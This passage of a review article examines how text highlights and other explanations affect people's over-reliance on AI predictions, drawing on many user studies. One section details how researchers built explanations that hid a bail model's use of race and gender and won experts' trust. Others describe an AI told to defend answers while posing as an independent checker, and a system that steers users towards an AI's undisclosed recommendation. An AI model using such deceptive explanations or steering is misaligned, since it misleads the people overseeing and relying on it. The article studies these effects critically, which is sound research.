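| Drawn by people | 92 of 128 | 72% | 51% |
| The answer only | 86 of 120 | 72% | 51% |

The last column assumes that each group accepted 95% of the right answers, which was the rate across all participants. Four more groups saw either written explanations or no explanations, and accuracy did not differ significantly between those groups either. Across the experiment, people accepted 515 of 544 right answers but caught only 283 of 544 wrong ones.

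Participants rated the human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, and they decided faster with them. But they found highlights that marked only the answer's location in the passage about as helpful as the human ones, so they may simply have liked being shown where to look.

Participants were most accurate with integrated gradients, the highlights with the lowest ratings. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people read more carefully when the highlights made less sense, and participants did take longer with integrated gradients. However, the differences in accuracy between the five groups could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Even if every decision is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between integrated gradients and human highlights runs from 19 points in favour of integrated gradients to 2 points in favour of human highlights.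 A reliable test of a gap this size would need about 45 people per group. Integrated gradients also produced only two more correct decisions than no highlights, so there is little reason to think that strange highlights help.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the wrong answers in the human group were mistakes people had made, while the other groups saw BERT's mistakes. A mistake that one person makes may well mislead others, which could have lowered the human group's accuracy regardless of the highlights. This can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the group that saw only the answer highlighted judged BERT's mistakes and did just as badly.

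People who trusted the AI more also made more mistakes (a correlation of −0.38). Half the AI's answers were wrong, so people who distrusted it were bound to do better. Participants also rated their trust at the end, and those who had noticed several wrong answers by then had good reason to give a low rating. The correlation therefore doesn't show that trust caused the mistakes.

Checking would help less if the AI were wrong less often than in this experiment, where 50% of its answers were wrong. If people still accepted 95% of right answers and caught 52% of wrong ones, they would make fewer errors by accepting every answer once the AI was right more than 91% of the time.

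### Relevance to the task and support for an answer

One passage states that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan only after his death, and adds in brackets that he was also posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The question was which title he received posthumously, and BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Conservative LRP highlighted words including "posthumously declared".

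Someone defending this answer would probably highlight the same remark in brackets, and this would look convincing. But the sentence about Khagan shows that the answer is wrong, and someone who only had to mark the words that matter for the question would surely include it.

Pafla and colleagues always showed highlights that supported the answer on the screen, so even a wrong answer came with highlights that made it look right. In the movie experiments, highlighted words were greyed out if they were irrelevant to the task. Relevance depends only on the text and the question, not on the classifier's prediction, so evidence against a wrong prediction could stay in colour.

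Greying doesn't separate the two completely, because the panel's answers mixed a word's relevance with its direction. Greying also applies only to the ten words LIME picked. If the classifier ignored a word that people would find relevant, that word had no colour to begin with.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *eTracer*, tested something close to this distinction. They asked 30 people to decide whether to use sentences from AI answers, given the source texts. When a source contradicted a sentence, the right decision was to leave it out. For those sentences, people made the right decision

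- 27.9% of the time without highlights
- 23.4% of the time when supporting evidence was green
- 51.9% of the time when contradicting evidence was also red.

Adding the red highlights made a clear difference (p = 0.0003), but the drop from 27.9% to 23.4% could be chance (p = 0.135). The test was also unusually easy for the red highlights, because human annotators had marked all the evidence and red appeared only where the right decision was to leave the sentence out. Participants could have left out every contradicted sentence by following the colour, but they kept almost half of them. A tool that sometimes marks the wrong evidence would presumably help less.

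The movie displays already showed words for both sides before any greying, which gave them an advantage over highlights that only support the answer. Part of the success of greying may depend on keeping that advantage.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference between showing people relevant text and showing them a justification. In the study, 162 people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, for fields such as where the research took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the field and the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

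| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Reliance | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Over-reliance | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the first two. The differences in overall accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People who read the justification accepted more than half of the wrong answers, while those who saw relevant paragraphs accepted about a fifth of them but rejected more of the right ones.

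The instructions may explain part of this difference. Irons and colleagues told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked that AI to defend the answer. It is fairly reasonable to accept an answer that has apparently passed a second check. The paragraphs weren't a pure test of relevance either, because the search that found them used the AI's answer as well as the question. But they were in the article's own words, so a reader could see that the answer wasn't there.

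### Highlighted facts in language-model answers

Highlights can also connect an answer to the facts it uses. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) developed Highlighted Chain of Thought. A language model repeats the question with the key facts marked, then writes out its reasoning and marks the same facts where it uses them. Each fact has the same colour in both places.

The researchers tested the display on 63 students, who each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with two minutes for each. The answers came from Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

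| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut the time taken by almost a quarter, but over-reliance rose from 28% to 45%. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported spread between students gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 31 points for this rise. The 5.7-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance.

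A scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the student as having judged the answer "incorrect". That counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right, and it would have happened more often in the slower group. If an extra 7% of that group's decisions timed out, that would explain the whole gap on right answers but only about 3 of the 17 points on wrong answers, unless timeouts were much more common on wrong answers. Most of the increase in over-reliance therefore probably came from the highlights.

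Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve decisions in practice, by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of questions, because models are usually right. On their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy if the model is right more than 75% of the time. But if it is right more than 78% of the time, people would get more decisions right by accepting every answer unread. Highlights could still be worthwhile for the time they save, but they are the best way to get more decisions right only in the narrow range between those two figures.

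Two of the mistakes that students accepted show how relevant highlights can fail. In one, the question asked how many field goals a football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model left the last one unmarked and answered "2". A reader who checked only the coloured facts would have found nothing wrong. A panel that marked relevant facts independently of the model could have prevented this.

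The other question asked how long a fog bank would take to cover a city. The model highlighted every relevant fact and set up the right calculation, but gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Even a perfect panel could not have helped, because the error was not in the highlights. A similar error could occur in a movie review when all the right words are in colour but the reader has to work out that the praise is sarcastic.

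Research on images has produced similar results. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced a model. The maps improved people's performance in some studies but more often had no effect, and they led people to agree with wrong predictions.

*HANSEL* (2026) is a possible exception. Its tool shows interactive evidence for answers found by web agents, AI systems that browse the web for a user. Participants correctly judged 67.9% of wrong answers with the tool and 60.7% without it, so the evidence did not appear to increase over-reliance. But these percentages fit 19 and 17 correct decisions out of 28, a difference far too small to show a benefit.

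### Highlights without an AI prediction

In all of these experiments, people may have been following the prediction as well as the highlights. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers highlights but no prediction. The workers had to decide whether an Amazon review was about a book, or whether a scientific abstract described a study involving older adults or technology for online social contact.

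Other crowd workers had made the highlights by marking the reasons for their own decisions. Two of the researchers then graded how useful each highlight was. In the main experiment, 1,337 workers saw no highlights, a combination of several people's highlights, or sets of texts in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% had useful highlights.

Good highlights mainly saved time. The median decision on an Amazon review took 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful, compared with 15.6 seconds without any. In a more demanding version of the task, with six long abstracts per page, highlights cut the median from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Highlights also made people more willing to start the task. 41% of the workers offered the highlighted version accepted it, compared with 23% of those offered the plain one.

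Good highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three questions. Amazon reviews left little room for improvement, since the median worker already got 94% right without help. For both kinds of abstract, the median without help was only 67%. With good highlights, it rose to 78% on the question about older adults, but that difference could be due to chance.

Poor highlights did harm, and mixing them with useful ones could be worse than showing only useless ones. On Amazon reviews, workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts were significantly less accurate than every other group, including those who never saw a useful one. Ramírez and colleagues think people learn to ignore highlights that are always bad, but keep paying attention when some are good, so the bad ones can mislead them.

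This is a concern for greying because its mistakes are mixed in with sensible choices. A reader who sees "this" and "to" greyed out in review after review has little reason to suspect a mistake when the display greys out a decisive "not".

The combined highlights most closely match the panel in the movie experiment. They coloured a word if at least a third of the people who had highlighted that text had marked it, and the colour was stronger when more people agreed. Individual workers were not significantly more accurate with them. When Ramírez and colleagues pooled the workers' decisions on each text, the results were slightly better with these highlights than without highlights on all three questions. The largest gain was from 0.830 to 0.845, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false "yes" answers.

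Ramírez and colleagues also tried using three programs to generate highlights. Depending on the program and the question, between 18% and 62% of the programs' highlights were useful, and none of the programs improved accuracy. When an abstract had nothing to do with technology for social contact, the program designed to answer questions still searched for a passage suggesting that it did. Workers would have needed a highlight showing what the study was about, or no highlight.

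## When the words people object to are the evidence they need

Most of the words that turned grey in the movie displays were harmless, such as "this" and "to". Other words look just as irrelevant to a task but would worry anyone who knew that the model was using them. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023) describes a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short online biographies and was trained on an unbalanced mix of men and women. In women's biographies, "surgery" counted most strongly towards "surgeon", and "she" most strongly against it.

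A panel asked which words show that someone is a surgeon would be unlikely to pick "she". A belief prediction model trained on the panel's answers would probably grey it out, along with "and" and "the", and the display would then play down the clearest sign that the classifier treats women differently. This is the main objection to greying, and it applies to any model whose faults show up in words that people consider irrelevant.

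### A bail model explained without race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) set out to mislead people with explanations. They began much as the designer of a greyed display would, by asking people what was relevant. Their 47 participants were law students with at least some familiarity with the American bail process, and 16 said they knew it in depth. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use, and which it should leave out, when predicting whether someone released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

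Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model whose if-then rules relied on race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. One rule applied only to African American defendants and classed men who paid no rent as risky. The model was right in 83% of test cases.

To explain the model, the researchers adapted MUSE, a method that searches for a short, readable set of rules that gives the same predictions as a model. They deleted every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and favoured sets that mentioned jail and missed court dates. The chosen set matched the model's prediction for 98.2% of test defendants, but its rules were based on factors the model had never used.

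Such a swap is possible because facts about people tend to go together. In the simplest case, two facts always have the same value, the model uses one and the explanation cites the other. Their predictions always match, yet the explanation is false. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove a limit for less perfect cases. The cleaned-up explanation disagrees with the model in at most

L + 2R + A

of all cases. L is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the model. R is how often the model disagrees with the best substitute that uses only acceptable facts, and A is the extra error from having to explain that substitute in acceptable terms. If L is 1%, R is 0.5% and A is zero, the misleading explanation gives a different prediction in at most 2% of cases, so comparing predictions would hardly expose it.

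Forty-one of the 47 students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Predictions matching the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of fact | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
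| Explanation with neither | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the wanted facts only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the misleading explanation made experts 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. That ratio is fragile because the groups were small. The percentages fit one student out of 11 in the top row and eight out of nine in the bottom one, and if a second student in the top row had trusted the model, the ratio would have been about five. The difference is still too large to put down to chance (p is about 0.001 on those counts). Most of the effect seems to come from leaving out race and gender, since adding the wanted facts made no difference when race and gender were present, and the rise from 70% to 88% is about one or two people. In their written reasons, the students also mainly cited whether they saw race and gender.

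This is a serious warning about letting people's idea of relevance shape an explanation, but the manipulation went much further than greying, which changes the colour of words that LIME picked without substituting an invented reason. The bail explanations also described a whole model, and the students judged whether to deploy it without deciding any individual cases. Someone can distrust a model in general and still follow it in a particular case, or the reverse.

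### Gendered words in biographies

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measured decisions on individual cases. They recruited 600 people to read 14 short biographies and say whether each described a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for every correct answer. Everyone saw an AI's predictions. One group saw no highlights, a second saw LIME highlights on task-relevant words, and a third saw LIME highlights on gendered words.

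Both sets of highlights accurately showed the words a model relied on, because each set came from a different model. One model could use only 543 words that are more common in the biographies of professors or teachers than in those of other occupations, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only the 214 words that best predicted a person's gender, which included pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". Schoeffer and colleagues chose biographies on which the two models made the same prediction with similar confidence, so the groups differed only in what they saw highlighted. They avoided easy biographies, and all the wrong predictions followed gender stereotypes. The AI mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

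The 2023 version of the paper by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl has the detailed figures. The over-reliance and under-reliance below are calculated from its shares of decisions. Those shares are consistent with the 12 biographies where the AI's prediction matched the stereotype, six of which it predicted correctly.

| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
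| Over-reliance | 50% | 54% | 49% |
| Under-reliance | 31% | 32% | 36% |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). With about 200 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four points, so a large benefit from either kind of highlight would probably have shown up.

The highlights did change how often people disagreed with the AI. People overrode 43.5% of its predictions when they saw gendered words and 39.0% when they saw task-relevant ones (p = 0.005). Gendered words made people more suspicious of both correct and wrong predictions. Compared with task-relevant highlights, gendered ones lowered over-reliance by about five percentage points and raised under-reliance by almost four. If the AI were right 85% of the time, the same changes would lower people's accuracy by about two points.

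The reason may be that every biography of a woman in this collection contains words like "she", whatever her job. When the AI predicted that a woman was a teacher, gendered highlights raised the share of people who overrode it from 58.7% to 63.4% if she was really a professor, and from 39.9% to 44.2% if she was a teacher. These increases are almost the same. A coloured "she" exposes a fault in the model, but the fault affects all the women, so readers can't use the highlight to tell which predictions are wrong.

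Irrelevant words were more informative in the movie experiments. They seem to have contributed more to the small 2023-era classifier's mistakes than to its correct predictions, so a reader could in principle use them to judge a single prediction.

Gendered highlights also changed who suffered from the mistakes.

| Mistake in the final decision | Person | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
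|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor taken for a teacher | Women | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| | Men | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Teacher taken for a professor | Women | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| | Men | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

Without highlights, people mistook women professors for teachers about 19 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to about 10 points, while highlighting task-relevant words widened it to 24. By this measure, highlighting the words people object to made their decisions fairer. But about half of the narrowing came from additional mistakes about men, which don't help if the aim is to recognise more of the women who are professors.

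Participants who saw gendered words highlighted rated the AI's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among those who saw task-relevant words highlighted. Both groups saw identical predictions, including the same three women professors misclassified as teachers, so sensible-looking highlights evidently made a pattern of biased mistakes seem fairer. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings had overridden 52% of predictions, and those who gave the highest had overridden 31%, but the balance between overrides that corrected a mistake and overrides that introduced one was about the same at every rating. Participants rated fairness after making their decisions, so it isn't clear how far a sense of unfairness caused them to override the AI.

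In the biographies, people who saw relevant-looking highlights agreed with more wrong predictions than people who saw gendered words, which counts against the hope that such highlights will reduce over-reliance. In the movie reviews, the greyed displays made people agree with fewer wrong predictions. Both findings can be true because the biographies showed a full set of coloured, relevant words that supported the AI, whereas greying adds no support. In the movie reviews, it removed more of the support for wrong predictions than of the evidence against them.

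The experiment can't show what would happen if a display toned down gendered words that the model used. Schoeffer and colleagues would have had to show the gendered model's highlights in grey to test this.

### Noticing a bad reason and acting on it

The objection to greying matters most if people who see a bad reason in full colour then reject the predictions that are wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and sorting biographies by occupation. The researchers identified three ways intuition led them to override the AI. Some participants already had a strong view of the answer, and some knew of a limitation that made the AI unreliable in that kind of case. Others saw that the features in the explanation clashed with their own sense of what mattered and took this as evidence against the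 prediction.

A coloured "she" should trigger the last of these, and that reaction does happen. But feature-based explanations still increased over-reliance overall, because it didn't happen often enough to outweigh their persuasive effect. The participants were mostly engineers, data scientists and researchers, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud probably also made them engage more with the explanations. If these people often missed or excused bad reasons, a casual reader is likely to do worse.

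The explanations that worked better showed two similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. People could use these cases to form a new idea of what mattered and to see where the AI tended to go wrong. Highlights show that a model uses a word, but not whether using it leads to mistakes.

People may also notice a bad reason and follow it anyway. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers had added invented genders to real loan records so that women appeared more likely to pay late, and had trained a model on the altered records. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Some participants also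 saw a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had counted for or against the loan.

When the chart included gender, participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, but they accepted fewer women than people who saw no chart did, and their decisions became less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions. Accuracy rose, but this is weak evidence that the charts helped. The researchers had made gender predictive in the data, so people could be more accurate by copying the model's bias.

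Goyal and colleagues got the opposite result from Schoeffer and colleagues, although both studies showed people plainly gendered reasons. Participants in the biography study disagreed with the AI more and narrowed the gap between men and women, while participants in the loan study widened it. The studies used different tasks, displays and measures of fairness, so it's hard to say which difference matters. But they do show that leaving an objectionable reason in full colour doesn't guarantee that people will correct for it.

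In another version of the loan task, the model could use the applicant's university but not their gender. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so the model could treat women worse without using the word "woman" or "she". Here the charts didn't help people recognise the unfairness but still made decisions less equal.

Greying would neither help nor hurt much with this kind of bias. A panel that saw nothing wrong with a college's name might leave it in colour, and readers would see it without realising what it stood for. The same goes for "dance" and "engineering" in the biographies. The objection to greying therefore applies to faults that people can recognise from a single word.

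When Goyal and colleagues showed participants the charts and also told them that the model was biased and which colleges women mostly attended, participants saw the model as less fair and accepted more women. Without the charts, the same information changed their opinion of the model but did not make their decisions more equal. People apparently needed to know both that the university indicated gender and how much it had counted for each applicant.

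### What people would leave out of a refusal

People who choose which reasons to see may leave out the ones that reveal a fault. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 698 people about invented AI decisions, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a movie recommendation. Each person read one scenario and ranked six written explanations. Some explanations listed every factor, while selective ones gave only the few that made a difference.

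Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, but in the loan scenario more of them favoured short ones that described what would have led to approval, or how the applicant differed from someone who got a loan. A selective explanation can evidently be more welcome when the decision is a simple yes or no.

In their comments, 135 people described particular facts as important or unnecessary. Those who had read about the loan most often named employment and income, and one wrote that "income matters". Across the loan and movie scenarios, 32 people said that facts such as gender, marriage or age were not useful, necessary or relevant. Some of them also worried about privacy and profiling.

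Ahn and colleagues illustrate the loan scenario with Jane, a 67-year-old retiree who has always been careful with money. A bank's AI refuses her a loan to renovate her home, and she wonders whether her age or her retirement was the reason. An explanation that followed the participants' comments would mention her income and leave out her age. If the AI had used her age, she would get a plausible answer without finding that out. Some people who object to profiling would therefore prefer an explanation that hides when it has happened.

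The survey measured people's preferences, and nobody had to decide whether the AI was right. It also assumed that every explanation was accurate. It therefore shows that these preferences could lead a designer to leave out important facts, but not how often this would cause a wrong decision. Ahn and colleagues recommend letting users open up parts of an explanation and ask why a fact matters, so that they don't just receive reasons that confirm a mistaken belief.

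They also write that letting users help create explanations reduces over-reliance, citing an experiment that is evidently the one by Lai and colleagues. That is a misreading. With the small 2023-era classifier, over-reliance fell when a panel had judged the words but not when the readers had judged them themselves.

### Whether a grey word is visible enough

Lai and colleagues' reply to the charge of concealment is that a grey word stays on the screen and the display still marks it as one the model used. On this view, a grey "she" could even act as a warning.

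The bail study gives the reply some support. The students reacted to whether race and gender appeared at all, and greying preserves that information. A reader who only wants to know whether a classifier uses gender can tell from a grey "she" as easily as from a red one. But the grey doesn't show whether the word counted for or against "surgeon", or how much, so a model that makes it harder for women to be recognised as surgeons would look the same as one that makes it easier.

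The reply also depends on readers knowing what grey means. On a computer screen, grey usually marks a button or menu item that is switched off. Someone who hadn't read the instructions carefully could easily conclude that the model had ignored the grey words, when in fact it had used them. A designer could check for this misunderstanding by asking people, after a few examples, which words had influenced the prediction.

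An even bigger problem is that the display uses the same grey for every word it classifies as irrelevant. The belief prediction model has only two categories, so it can't separate merely useless words from words a model shouldn't use. After seeing "the", "and" and "to" in grey in text after text, readers will probably learn to skip grey words and so miss "she".

This would be fairly easy to improve. The panel could judge separately whether each word helps with the task and whether it would be wrong for the model to use it. The display could then grey out the useless words and conspicuously mark the improper ones, while keeping the colour that shows which way they pushed the prediction. The panel would still miss substitutes like the women's colleges. To find those, the designer would need to compare the model's predictions for men and women, then tell readers about any gap, as Goyal and colleagues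 did.

It is unclear how much the grey words protect people, because Lai and colleagues tested greying out highlights but not removing them. If people decided just as well with the highlights removed, the grey words probably weren't acting as a warning, and greying would conceal a model's faults about as thoroughly as removing the highlights. If people did worse without the grey words, the reply would be much stronger.

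The gendered model that Schoeffer and colleagues built would be well suited to a direct comparison. One group would see the words the model relies on in full colour, another would see them in grey, and a third would see them without highlights. After deciding on the biographies, participants would say whether they thought the AI had used gender. Detecting a four-point difference in accuracy would take about 200 people per group. The question about gender might need far fewer, since leaving race and gender out of the bail explanations changed the students' answers by 60 percentage points or more.

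## Other ways of deciding which part of an explanation people see

Greying relies on people's opinions about which words matter, and those opinions can be wrong. A designer could instead observe what people decide after seeing different explanations, then show the ones that work best. Another option is to leave out part of an explanation so that readers have to work out the rest.

### Learning from quiz players' scores

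Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question consists of four or five clues. The clues appear word by word, from the most obscure to the easiest. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, and gains ten points for a correct answer or loses five for a wrong one. An AI based on BERT helped each player by showing its current best guess. A second program, the selector, switched these explanations on or off for each question:

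- the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each;
- four similar examples from its training data;
- highlighted words in the question, the examples or both;
- a colour signal, called Autopilot, that recommended when to interrupt.

Some of these make sense only together, which left 20 combinations. Before each question, the selector predicted the player's score under every combination, using the question, the AI's confidence and the player's record so far. It usually picked a promising combination, but also tried ones it had little data on. Correct answers earned more points the earlier they came, with 0.3 points halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end.

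Twenty crowd workers answered 60 questions each, and 20 experts competed over 144. Some players had the selector, while others saw every explanation, a random combination or only Autopilot. Another group of crowd workers saw only the AI's guess. Players with the selector had the highest average scores. Experts with the selector also outscored the AI playing alone, while crowd workers with it roughly matched the AI and scored only slightly higher than those who saw every explanation.

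If the researchers divided the players evenly, each condition had only four crowd workers or five experts, so one strong player could account for the lead. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests.

With the experts, the selector ended up showing highlights on the question most often, then the training examples, then the list of guesses. An earlier study by the same researchers had ranked the three in the same order of usefulness. But the selector needed about 60 questions to reach this ranking, and the crowd workers' game ended after 60, which may be why the crowd workers gained so little over seeing all three.

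The selector also needs the right answer after every question. A quiz provides it, but someone using a classifier at work often never finds it out. Greying doesn't require users to supply right answers, because people can say which words are relevant without knowing whether the classifier is correct.

Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report over-reliance, and a selector that maximises scores could increase it. The AI was much better at the quiz than unaided crowd workers, so an easy way to raise their scores was to get them to agree with it more often. Players who saw only Autopilot scored lower than the AI did alone, so they evidently didn't just copy it, and ignoring its advice lowered their scores overall. A more persuasive display would probably have raised their scores, but it would also have led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

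### Steering people towards the AI's choice

*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) made agreement the explicit goal. Participants had three million virtual yen to trade one company's shares over 60 simulated days. Each day they placed a provisional order, saw an AI's forecast of the share price and placed a final order. The forecast gave the chances that the price would rise, fall or stay about level.

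Nine explanations were available. Three were heat maps of the price chart, one for each possible forecast, and six were sentences written by the language model GPT-4V, two for each forecast. Showing or hiding each of them gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The researchers' system, X-Selector, used one model to work out a profitable order and another to predict what the participant would order after seeing each combination. It then showed the combination that minimised

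| predicted order of the participant − order recommended by the AI |

Participants saw the forecast but not the recommended order. Fukuchi and Yamada hid the order to give them more autonomy, but it is unclear how people can knowingly reject a recommendation they haven't seen.

The researchers tested X-Selector on two stretches of trading. In the first, with 39 participants, the forecasts were right 75% of the time. X-Selector brought people's orders closer to the recommended ones, and its users generally made more money than people who saw all nine explanations or only those for the likeliest forecast. In the second, with 35 participants, the forecasts were right 33% of the time, no better than guessing. X-Selector did not bring orders closer to the recommended ones, and its users did worse than people who saw all nine explanations.

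Even the good result is weak evidence. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to X-Selector. Everyone in a group also traded the same 60 days, so the outcome depends on a few price swings. The model that predicted people's orders was trained on data from other people trading on those same days, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real market.

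In yes-or-no decisions, the effect of steering on people's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose steering makes people accept ten percentage points more of both the correct and the wrong predictions. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, people's accuracy changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points, which is a gain of seven points at 85% AI accuracy, no change at 50% and a loss of two points at 40%. Over-reliance rises by ten points in every case. Greying picks words without regard to the prediction. With a panel's judgements and a small 2023-era classifier, it improved decisions on newly drawn reviews even though half the predictions were wrong, a level of AI accuracy at which this kind of steering could not have improved them.

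In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada review a related experiment in which a robot stressed some explanations by raising its voice, swinging an arm and lighting up its eyes. This is closer to greying than X-Selector is, because the robot changed the emphasis without hiding anything. Of the 51 participants, 16 followed the recommended orders closely and earned the most. Another 11 traded against them at first and earned the least, but the recommended orders were profitable in that period, so trading against them was likely to go badly. Fukuchi and Yamada suggest weaker steering for people who distrust the system, and say the method still needs to be tested with an unreliable AI, the case that matters most for over-reliance.

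### Training explanations on people's decisions

Both of these systems choose among ready-made explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write new ones that help people decide correctly. People had to judge whether a short text was written by a person or an AI. The human texts were Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each from a summary.

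The explanations never stated an answer. Each was a list of two to six hints of the form "Look for…", such as a kind of phrasing with a short example. The training had three steps:

1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts, with hints written by leading language models. They were right only 51.3% of the time.
2. The researchers trained a simulator on these decisions to predict how likely people were to answer "AI" or "human" after seeing a given text and set of hints.
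3. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6, to write better hints. It produced eight sets for each text, and its reward for each set was the logarithm of the simulator's estimate of the chance that a person would answer correctly.

In the final experiment, 1,277 other volunteers made 14,789 decisions about 678 new texts. The table shows how often they were right. The first row is an estimate from the researchers' statistical model, and the other rows are raw percentages. The two hardly differ where both are available.

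| Hints | AI-written texts | Human-written texts | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Trained on which hints people preferred | 45.0% | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| Trained on whether the model's own answer was right | 48.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Trained on decisions by a simulated reader | 48.2% | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Trained on people's decisions | 60.7% | 66.6% | 63.7% |

The gain over the best alternative is more than eight points, far too large to be chance. A second task gave a similar result. People who guessed from a speech in Congress whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican were right 50.7% of the time without hints and 61.7% with hints trained on decisions.

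Designers who ask people what they want from an explanation may end up with one that people prefer but that doesn't help them, as in the second row. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between pairs of hints and trained a model on them. People preferred the model's hints to the original ones 62.2% of the time, but the hints did not help them recognise AI-written texts. In the training data, people chose the longer option 58.7% of the time when the two differed by more than 50 words.

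It is less clear what the successful model learned, and it may mostly be guessing whether a person or an AI wrote the text and then hinting at the answer. The same phrase can support either answer, depending on how a hint describes it. In an example from Shu and colleagues, an AI-written post contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous", which a hint can describe as a neatly balanced contrast, suggesting an AI, or as informal emotive language, suggesting a person. A language model classified the hints by which answer they supported. When the text was AI-written, it classified 81.4% of the hints from the model trained on people's decisions as pointing towards AI, compared with under 40% for every other method.

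If so, the hints work as disguised predictions, and not very efficient ones. Another version of Qwen 3.6, trained to give its own answer, was right 85.6% of the time. People who accepted that answer would have done much better than people who read the hints. Shu and colleagues withheld the answer so that it wouldn't sway people, but the experiment therefore can't measure over-reliance, because people saw no prediction to agree with. A further analysis could estimate over-reliance by treating each hint as a prediction and checking how often people followed the misleading ones.

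The simulator also overestimated how well people would do with the hints trained to score well on it. It predicted that people would get 71.2% right, 7.5 points more than they did. Its predictions for the other three trained models were accurate or too low. Overestimates like this are common when training against a model of people, because the training favours whatever the simulator overrates.

Greying would probably fail when the task is to tell AI-written texts from human ones. People who can't tell them apart are unlikely to know which words distinguish them, so a panel's judgements would be of little use. For movie reviews, where people do know which words matter, about 40 people judging ten reviews each provided enough data for greying. Training on decisions required thousands of volunteers, four months and a large set of texts with known answers.

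### Leaving part of the explanation out

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into two main groups. The first helps people understand the AI and its reliability, and the second pushes them to consider the evidence for themselves. Greying mostly belongs to the first group. Designs in the second group often use cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they can't accept an answer without thinking. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

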